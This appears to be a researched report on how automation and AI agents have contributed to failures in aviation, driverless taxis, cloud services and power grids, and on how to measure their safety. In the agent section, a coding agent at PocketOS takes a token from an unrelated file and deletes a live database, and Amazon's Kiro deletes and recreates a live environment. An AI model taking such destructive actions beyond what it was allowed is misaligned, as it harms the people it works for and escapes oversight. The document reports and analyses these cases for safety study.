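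ACAS X is somewhere between a fixed-rule machine and a learned one. Its individual choices were calculated rather than written by hand, but they don't change in flight, and engineers can inspect them. The calculation allows for pilots who respond slowly and aircraft that move unpredictably, which should help in encounters like Überlingen. Engineers flew 279 scripted encounters during development and then tested the airliner version in ordinary flights for nine months. These tests improved the system, but they were far too small to measure its effect on collisions.

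### The long fall in airline accidents

Katz and colleagues report that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year. Over the same period, the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million flight hours. The current rate is very uncertain because, at today's traffic levels, it amounts to only about one collision every nine years.

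Other fatal airline accidents have also become much rarer per flight, and recent years have had only a handful worldwide. Perrow wrongly predicted that growing air travel would guarantee a catastrophic accident every month. No jet airliner was in a mid-air collision for nine years, until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS worked as intended, but it doesn't issue instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground.

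Automation increased throughout this period, but many other things improved too. Radar began to show controllers each aircraft's identity and height, and training and procedures got better. TCAS was not in widespread use until the mid-1990s, more than 20 years after the start of the period.

A rough calculation shows how much these other changes must have mattered. If aircraft flew at random, eight times as much traffic would raise the collision rate per flight hour eightfold, because each aircraft would meet eight times as many others. The rate instead fell nearly 100-fold, which made it nearly 800 times lower than random flying would produce. Even if TCAS reduced the rate 62-fold, other changes must have reduced it by a further factor of about 13. Real aircraft don't fly at random and the airspace they use has changed, so the exact figure means little. Some of the other improvements were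 also automated, including the alarms that warn controllers of a possible collision.

Comparing airliners with private aircraft doesn't settle the matter either. In the United States, private and other general aviation aircraft have mid-air collisions at about 160 times the airliner rate. Most of them lack collision avoidance systems, but they also crowd together near airports, and their pilots often rely on seeing one another.

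The overall airline record includes accidents that automation helped to cause, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, so it is good evidence that automation and a high level of safety are compatible. But the industry reached that record partly by learning from disasters. American regulators required collision avoidance systems on large aircraft after two major collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986. Operators of a system that has one catastrophe in 50 years can't learn this way, or at least not quickly.

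### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the most useful accident record for a machine that acts alone and whose behaviour is largely learned. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, has checked that record independently. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

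Waymo had to report minor bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read a description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. According to Collision Repair Mag, human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing only for chance in a count as small as 64, the 95% range for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

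The result varied a lot between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change Waymo's rate by about half. The overall 68% reduction also depends on how the miles were divided between cities, which differed between Waymo and human drivers.

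The comparison also depends on which crashes researchers judge to be reportable. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the crash descriptions. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61% lower than the human rate.

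The companies write the descriptions, which is a more awkward problem. Jang found 512 crashes where the company named a police agency elsewhere in its report. The language model classed nearly half of these as not reportable because the description didn't mention the police. Any method that relies on the descriptions could therefore miss reportable crashes, although the police sometimes attend minor ones too.

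Other studies use different outcomes. Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises its results. An earlier study of insurance claims, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes, avoids the problem of unreported crashes. EVwire reports Waymo's own figures up to March 2026, which have not been peer-reviewed.

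| Evidence | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for injury | 92% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% |
| Waymo's peer-reviewed study | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| Waymo's 2026 figures | More than 220 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 94% |

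The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, and Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower. This suggests that Waymo's advantage doesn't come only from people driving older cars.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 45 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about three crashes, compared with about 48 at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99%, allowing only for chance. Deaths are even rarer, so any estimate for them would be less certain.

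The reduction in injuries is partly due to driverless cars often being empty when they crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the vehicle, and estimated that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. Travelling empty between passengers may make driverless taxis safer, but it doesn't show that the machine drives better.

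Jang also looked at the kinds of crashes, using reports from every company that operates driverless cars. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. These proportions don't give a crash rate, but they make it unlikely that the low rate results only from how companies report crashes.

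On this evidence, Waymo's cars crash considerably less often on city streets than the average driver does. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller. The IIHS study also excludes motorways, where Waymo had not yet operated without a driver. Waymo's cars can receive guidance from remote staff, so the record is for the cars and staff together.

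### A fleet that stops all at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. According to Waymo, its cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting for a reply stopped in the road, some at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

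An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours. The staff normally receive 100 requests an hour and can answer 300. In a power cut, each car needs help after every half-hour of driving. The staff can still release only 300 cars an hour, so about 150 are moving at any time and the other 850 are waiting.

The cars had separate batteries, brakes and sensors, but they shared the same software and remote staff. The power cut therefore led to a common-cause failure, even though the cars had not lost power. Human drivers also struggle at dead traffic lights, but they don't all depend on the same remote staff. Floods have also caused trouble for the fleet. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods.

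Such a day barely shows up in crash statistics, because a stationary car rarely injures anyone. Stopping may well be the safest thing for the car's passenger, but a line of stationary cars can block a fire engine. If a power grid stopped in the same way, the stoppage itself would be the accident.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures come one at a time or all together. Suppose each of 1,000 machines fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each day, and the operator can easily cope. If they all fail together, nothing happens for nearly three years on average, and then the whole service stops. A 90-day trial of machines that fail together would have a 91% chance of recording no failures.

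Accident rates for cars are weak evidence about infrastructure. Millions of car crashes happen, mostly independently of one another, so researchers can measure a machine's effect within a few years. The main fear about power grids and air traffic networks is of rare failures in which one fault spreads.

### The missing measurements for infrastructure

There is little evidence of this quality for AI in power grids, pipelines, railways or nuclear plants. The grid studies by Rafy, Xia, and Mai and colleagues measured blocked commands or dangerous combinations found in simulations. They did not compare outages before and after a machine went into service. Positive train control is the closest infrastructure example, but it follows fixed rules, and the figures for it don't separate its effect from that of other improvements. Most grid operators in the survey that CSIS cites did not use AI in daily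 operations, so there may not yet be much experience to measure.

Operators could collect better data by introducing machines in stages. A company with 20 similar control areas could choose ten at random to receive the machine first and compare them with the other ten for a year or two. The FAA could have done this with SMART by switching it on at a few of its 22 en route centres at a time. If all the centres start using it at about the same time, there will be no comparison group. A staged introduction would still miss failures that appear only when every area has the machine, so the operator would need to keep measuring afterwards.

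The operator should record the number of failures, the size of each, and whether failures in different areas had the same cause. For a grid, it should also record how heavily it loaded its lines, to show whether the owners have used up spare capacity. Near misses would give earlier results than blackouts. They might include the minutes a line spent over its limit, or the times a person or a protective layer had to stop the machine. However, researchers would first have to check that fewer near misses mean fewer blackouts.

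American driverless-car companies must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, and only Waymo has published enough mileage data for a comparison. Regulators could start by requiring every company to report its mileage, how often its cars ask remote staff for help, how long the cars wait for an answer, and the most cars that have stopped at once.

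## Failures in which automation was part of the cause

Until operators of infrastructure collect figures like these, much of the evidence about their machines will come from individual failures. A case history can show what a machine did, what people could see at the time, and whether a more capable machine would have done better, but it can't give an accident rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

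The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with a fixed-rule program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Each activation could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Pilots could stop MCAS and reverse the movement with their trim switches, but after five seconds it started again if the sensor reading was still high.

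On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

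Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had to work out what was happening from the aircraft's behaviour. The aircraft was supposed to display an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and counter it within seconds, whatever other alarms were sounding.

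After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to respond to such movements by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. On 10 March 2019, one of the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa, and the crew switched off the motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and traced the false reading to a fault in the aircraft. American investigators agreed about MCAS but thought that a bird had probably hit the sensor. They also thought that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to how the crew had managed speed and trim.

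The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Comparing the two readings was enough to catch the fault, though a much more capable machine might have worked out from the aircraft's speed and climb that the faulty reading was impossible. The military tanker that Boeing had cited to regulators already had a version of MCAS that used more than one sensor.

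### Cloud automation that removed working capacity

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Customers' programs find AWS's DynamoDB database through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated processes erased the database's addresses in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025.

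A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan for spreading traffic across the available machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations, so that the work continues if one of them fails. That night, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
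2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B quickly applied one of them to every address and began deleting plans that were much older.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its own, which was by then very old. It did not repeat the check.
4. Enactor B's clean-up deleted the old plan, and every address for the database disappeared with it.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Connections to the database failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. AWS says some of its internal tools needed repair before recovery could continue.

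Other services took about 12 hours longer to recover, partly because of another automated program. This program manages AWS's physical servers and must regularly renew a record, called a lease, for each one before it can start new work there. Many leases ran out while the database was unreachable, and the program then tried to renew them all. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 4,000 in time. With 20,000 in the queue, it handles the first 5,000 and then reaches only expired requests. These rejoin a queue that now takes 15 minutes to get through, so they expire again before their turn, and the program stays busy without renewing any more leases. AWS had no procedure for this, so its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which emptied the queues.

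By then AWS also had a backlog of network settings to distribute, and new servers were going into service before their connections worked. An automated health check therefore took some working equipment out of use. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the part of the system that was removing capacity. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

GitHub, a service where programmers store and test code, had an outage on 17 August 2026 that also began with automation meant to keep it running. GitHub used autoscaling, which adds computing capacity as demand rises. For one service, the autoscaling policy measured the load on the service but not on its sidecar, a helper program that handles its network traffic. When traffic reached a new peak, the sidecar hit its limit and autoscaling added no capacity. GitHub (2026) reports that the overload spread to the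 equipment that distributes traffic and then to the systems that check users' identities. A bug made other programs repeat their failed requests, which added traffic. Automated monitoring detected the errors, and engineers traced them to one data centre, cut off the saturated equipment there and blocked the repeated requests.

In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), GitHub's chief technology officer writes that no change to code or configuration caused the outage. He gives its length as 7 hours and 47 minutes, 12 minutes longer than the figure in the company's monthly report. An earlier GitHub statement had blamed a "misconfigured policy". Both explanations can be true if the policy had been wrong for some time but did no harm until traffic grew. The number of changes programmers save to GitHub each month had roughly doubled since April, from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion.

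The software engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses the GitHub case in Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*. He has long suspected that major outages often involve unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability. The Enactors, the health checks and the autoscaling all fit that description. But GitHub had another, shorter outage nine days later, in which a database was overloaded and no automatic safeguard limited the incoming work. Engineers had to set limits by hand, and at first set them too high.

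### AI agents with permission to delete

The machines in the cases above followed fixed rules, but a smaller AWS failure in December 2025 involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Engineers had allowed Kiro to change a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report, which puts the interruption at 13 hours. The failure affected one service, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

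Amazon responded that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also said that no customer had contacted the company about the interruption.

Critics thought this let the agent and the company off too lightly. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody else had to approve the change. AWS didn't require a second person's review for access to live systems until afterwards. Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, accuses Amazon in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* of blaming its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI, and points out that reviews need people while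 Amazon has been laying off thousands. Quinn doesn't claim that coding agents are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages are unusually frequent.

The two accounts are compatible. Somebody gave the agent more access than it should have had, and the agent used it destructively. Amazon's explanation is a good reason to correct the permissions, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete a live system. Amazon has not published what the engineer asked for, what Kiro displayed before it acted, or whether anyone approved the deletion, so outsiders can't judge whether a better agent would have avoided the outage. AWS promises public reports only on events with broad and significant effects, which this outage did not have. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer its own explanation.

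Other incidents are more disputed. The Financial Times described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. After several failures of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the company said that AI tools had played a part in only one, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated internal documents. But Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

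There is a more detailed account of a deletion on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. It comes mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, a digital key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the command. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and no step required a person's confirmation.

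Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The backups appeared to have gone too, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars the rental firms had no record of, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the missing data about 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane got in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

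When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that produced the action. Other records could confirm that the rules existed and that nobody had asked for a deletion, but it is harder to establish why the agent made it.

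Railway disputes part of Crane's account. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps backups off site, and that the deletion only made them look unavailable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older interface, meant for software, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

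### What greater capability would have changed

| Failure | Kind of machine | Trigger | What people could see | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Fixed rules | False reading from one sensor | Stall warning, conflicting instruments, nose moving down | None; both aircraft lost |
| AWS, October 2025 | Fixed rules | Long delay in one Enactor | Failed connections at once, the cause after 50 minutes | Over 2½ hours for the database, about 14½ for most services |
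| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | AI agent | Engineers let it change a live system | Not public | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | AI agent | Login details that did not match | Missing database, backups apparently gone | About two days |
| GitHub, August 2026 | Fixed rules | New peak in traffic | Errors and slow responses | About 7¾ hours |

More capable machines would probably have helped most at AWS and GitHub, mainly before the failures. AWS's software checked a plan's age once at the start rather than each time an Enactor changed an address. This is a well-known type of programming error, and a capable machine reviewing the code might have found it. At GitHub, a machine that compared the autoscaling policy with how the service was built could have detected that nothing was measuring the sidecar. Once the failures had begun, a machine could have shortened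 the 50 minutes that AWS's engineers needed for diagnosis. But an AI agent that depended on the same database, or on the internal tools that had stopped working, might also have been unavailable.

False data and the design of MCAS caused the 737 MAX crashes. MCAS worked as specified, but its design let it act repeatedly on a false reading from a single sensor. A more capable program limited to that sensor would have had no other reading to check against. It might have treated the pilots' repeated corrections as a sign that something was wrong, but only if Boeing had designed it to take them into account.

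Kiro and PocketOS are harder to classify. A more careful agent would have checked what it was about to delete, and newer models may well do this more reliably. Crane mainly blames the safeguards at Cursor and Railway, and notes that he was already using one of the best models he could buy, with written instructions not to run destructive commands. The agent's skill also contributed to the damage, because a less resourceful one might not have found the token and would have had to stop and ask. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo.

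Like a protective layer, the delay can guard against mistakes nobody foresaw, whereas checking a plan's age before each change prevents only one particular error in one program. But the delay can't be used for actions that can't wait two days, such as MCAS moving the tail.

### Accidents in physical infrastructure

No public investigation appears to have attributed a serious accident in a power grid, railway, pipeline or air traffic system to an AI agent. Officials found no sign that AI had triggered the ground stop of November 2026. The agent failures at AWS and PocketOS interrupted services and deleted data. Their physical consequences were indirect, as when drivers could not collect their cars.

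In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, written in August, Hochstein (2026) still treats a major outage made worse by AI agents as a future event. He predicts that agents will repair many ordinary faults, until they meet one they can't handle and make it worse by trying to repair it. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the changes the agents had made and whatever the agents were still doing. He bases this prediction partly on security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would have.

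Few operators appear to let agents act in infrastructure, so the absence of accidents so far is only weak evidence that agents are safe there. An agent's part in a failure may also be hard to find afterwards. A log may record only that an authorised account sent a command, and Amazon's edited document suggests that an early mention of AI is sometimes removed from later versions.

### What case histories leave out

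Case histories rarely show how often automation prevents a failure. AWS's DNS automation maintains hundreds of thousands of records for services such as DynamoDB and routinely adjusts them when hardware breaks. Nobody writes a public report when it does this correctly. GitHub's August report contains an exception. On 27 August, one of the AI models GitHub offers began failing at an outside supplier. Users who had chosen the automatic setting got a different model and noticed nothing. GitHub mentioned them only because other users' requests had failed.

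Press coverage can distort a count of the failures. Suppose engineers and AI agents each make a million equally difficult changes a year, and the engineers cause 50 outages while the agents cause 20. If journalists report every outage involving an agent but only one in ten of the others, the public will read about 20 failures by agents and five by engineers, although the agents caused fewer than half as many outages. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be right, but the company gave no figures for the changes or failures it was comparing.

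Reports also make a single defect look more decisive than it was. Hochstein points out that complex systems always contain defects and usually keep working, so a defect can't explain an outage by itself. GitHub's autoscaling policy contributed to the outage only in combination with the traffic, the sidecar, the repeated requests and the way users logged in. Public reports often omit the history that would explain such a combination, such as whether the policy was older than the sidecar it left out.

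Rescues by people can also go unrecorded. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. When MCAS pushed the nose down, they switched off the motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely. They did not record in the maintenance log that they had received a stall warning or switched off the motor, so the next morning's crew took off without knowing about either.

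## Whether AI agents can handle failures nobody has seen before

The crew that landed the Lion Air jet the evening before its crash faced a failure their manual did not describe. Two essays from August 2026 disagree about how AI agents would handle such a failure. Both are about cloud services, where engineers take turns being on call to respond to alarms at any hour.

### Tane's proposal and Hochstein's reply

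In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies built the on-call system around a shortage of human attention. They set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often. An agent can be woken far more often, so it could check thousands of weaker signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for that day of the week. It would close the false alarms, investigate the rest and repair what it could. It would call a person only for something "genuinely novel", and hand over the evidence it had collected. Tane also wants agents to check every software change before release for ways it could cause an outage.

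Tane is less clear about how much agents should do alone. In his diagram, a repair can be automated or submitted as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that a person accepts or rejects. Elsewhere he writes that the engineer's job is to say yes or no. An agent that only proposes repairs is much less dangerous than one that carries them out. Tane is building a product based on his idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

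Hochstein wrote his forecast of a major incident partly in reply to Tane. Tane expects an agent to notice when it cannot handle a failure and call a person. Hochstein doubts that agents will hand over in time, and expects people to get involved only after the agents have tried several repairs. He can imagine engineers having to fight agents that keep repeating the same failed repairs. He does not expect better models to solve this, because he thinks agents become harder to predict as they become more capable.

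The two agree that agents can repair many ordinary faults. They disagree about whether an agent can tell when a fault is not ordinary, and a high success rate doesn't show that it can. Suppose a service raises 1,000 alarms a year, ten of which involve something new. An agent that handles all 990 familiar alarms correctly and calls a person for eight of the new ones has acted correctly 99.8% of the time, but either of the remaining two could lead to an incident like Hochstein's. An agent can also be too cautious. If it mistakes 5% of the familiar alarms for new ones, it makes about 50 unnecessary calls a year alongside the eight useful ones, and engineers may stop taking its calls seriously.

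Engineers in other fields have faced a similar problem. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, a standard under which engineers define the conditions a system can operate in and design it to detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. For example, a driverless car might stop when snow covers the road markings. But engineers can write such a check only for conditions they have thought of, so a cloud service can enter an unfamiliar state while every measurement they check looks normal.

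Tane suggests that companies start with a two-week trial. They would choose their noisiest alarm, have an agent post its diagnosis before any engineer looks, and count how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a good way to find out whether an agent can clear false alarms, but a poor test of whether it can handle failures nobody has seen before. If the alarm sounds 20 times a day and one alarm in 1,000 comes from a new kind of failure, there is a 76% chance that the trial will include no new failures.

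Some companies already use agents with narrower permissions as first responders. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how its model, Claude, responds when the automated process that builds and releases the company's software fails. Anthropic sells Claude, so the account is also an advertisement. The company has published a kit for setting up a similar agent, with instructions drawn from a team's past incidents. Those instructions will help least with a new kind of failure, and the agent could mislead engineers with a wrong diagnosis. But it could not cause the incident that Hochstein fears, because it can only read data, diagnose a fault and call a person, and cannot change anything.

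### What the tests measure

Researchers have built several benchmarks for agents that run cloud systems. In OpenRCA, a model uses recorded logs and measurements to try to identify when a failure began, which component caused it and why. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent investigates a fault introduced into a running cloud application and tries to repair it. The original scores on all three come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newer agents Tane has in mind.

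A company can also test an agent on recordings of past incidents. SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026) describes an on-call agent whose developers record live investigations and replay them to each new version of the model. Real investigations include misleading clues and irrelevant faults that a scripted test might leave out. But if the agent restarts a server that the original engineers left alone, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Replays can test an agent's diagnosis, but not whether its repairs would have made the failure worse.

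In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, organised by the French grid operator RTE, programs have to keep a simulated power grid running as demand changes and lines go out of service. Some rounds include a simulated opponent that disconnects lines at awkward moments. The timing is unpredictable, but the loss of a line is the best-known failure in the industry. PowerAgentBench, which tests agents built on language models, varies the state of the grid and hides the scoring program, but it never gives the agents false data, according to Xia. That is a serious gap, because false information sometimes misled the agents in Xia's own experiments.

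Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) report a more recent result in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. In their design, the language model plans the work and calls conventional grid software for every calculation, and a separate check must approve each result before an operator sees it. They tested one such agent, GridDebugAgent, on 39 contingency cases, in which the loss of equipment can push a grid past its limits. It repaired 17 of them and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%. They compared the agent with a language model working without the software, so the result doesn't show how many cases a grid engineer would have repaired. The test also involved a kind of failure that operators already search for every few minutes.

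The design partly addresses Hochstein's concern. When a result fails the check, the agent can retry a limited number of times before it reports failure. A similar limit would stop an agent in a live system from repeating a bad repair indefinitely, but it would not help if the first attempt did the damage.

### Why scripted faults are familiar faults

Someone has to know about a fault already to write a script that causes it, and has to know the right answer to score the agent automatically. Typical scripts stop a program, fill a disk or enter a wrong network address. A benchmark can run these scripts at random times and places so that no two tests are identical, but a language model was probably trained on thousands of descriptions of each kind of fault.

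Combining faults makes the test harder. A list of 20 faults gives 190 pairs, and some pairs may interact in ways that surprise even the people who wrote the list. Testers can also disturb a system without deciding in advance what should go wrong. In the AWS failure of October 2025, one program was unusually slow while another was working quickly. A script that slowed programs at random might have produced the same failure before anyone knew it was possible. Someone would then have had to work out the cause by hand before scoring the agent's diagnosis.

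In a fair test of how an agent handles unfamiliar failures, people outside its development team would create the failures after the model's training had ended and keep them secret. They could adapt recent outages whose causes do not appear in the training data. The test system would have to respond realistically to whatever the agent did, including by getting worse. Some of the data should be missing or wrong, as in real emergencies, and in some cases the right decision should be to do nothing or call a person. Experienced engineers should take the same test with the same tools and time.

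The scoring matters as much as the failures. These invented results are for 50 unfamiliar failures:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the failure | 28 | 36 | 32 |
| Asked for help before doing any harm | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Made the failure worse | 2 | 10 | 3 |

Most operators of a power grid would prefer Agent A to Agent B, because B made the failure worse five times as often. A benchmark that counted only repairs would still rank B above the engineers.

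### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

No benchmark of this kind exists for a national power grid, but the blackout in Spain and Portugal that Dalrymple discussed can show what an agent would have faced. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and other European bodies has since published its final report. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the association of European grid operators, calls the event the first of its kind. Grid operators mostly prepare for a sudden shortage of power, but excessive voltage caused this blackout.

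Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long power lines produce reactive power when they carry little current, so the voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing. Operators can lower the voltage by having generators absorb reactive power or by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb it.

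Spanish rules made wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. At the highest proportion the rules allowed, a plant absorbed about one unit of reactive power for every five units of ordinary power. If plants at that proportion cut their output by 500 megawatts, they would absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, and the voltage would rise. If it rose far enough, protective equipment would disconnect other plants. Those plants would stop absorbing reactive power too, and the voltage would rise further.

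Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence in detail:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage begins to climb. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts |
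| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz disconnect, and the grid loses another 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, with a further loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The first warnings came days earlier. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, describes a voltage rise of about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes on 22 April. In the southwest, the voltage passed Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts, and protective equipment disconnected some large users. Two days later the voltage fell by about as much, just as fast. Two Spanish generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and would presumably prefer the blame to fall on the grid operator, Red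 Eléctrica. The review also used the panel's earlier factual report rather than its final one.

On the night of 27 April, one of the two generators that Red Eléctrica had chosen to control the voltage in the southwest became unavailable. Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. Spain began the next day with fewer large generators controlling the voltage than on any other day recorded in 2025. There were hours in which better judgement could have helped. An agent that connected the missing generator with the swings earlier that week might have asked for a replacement. A much simpler program could also have counted the generators and raised an alarm when there were too few.

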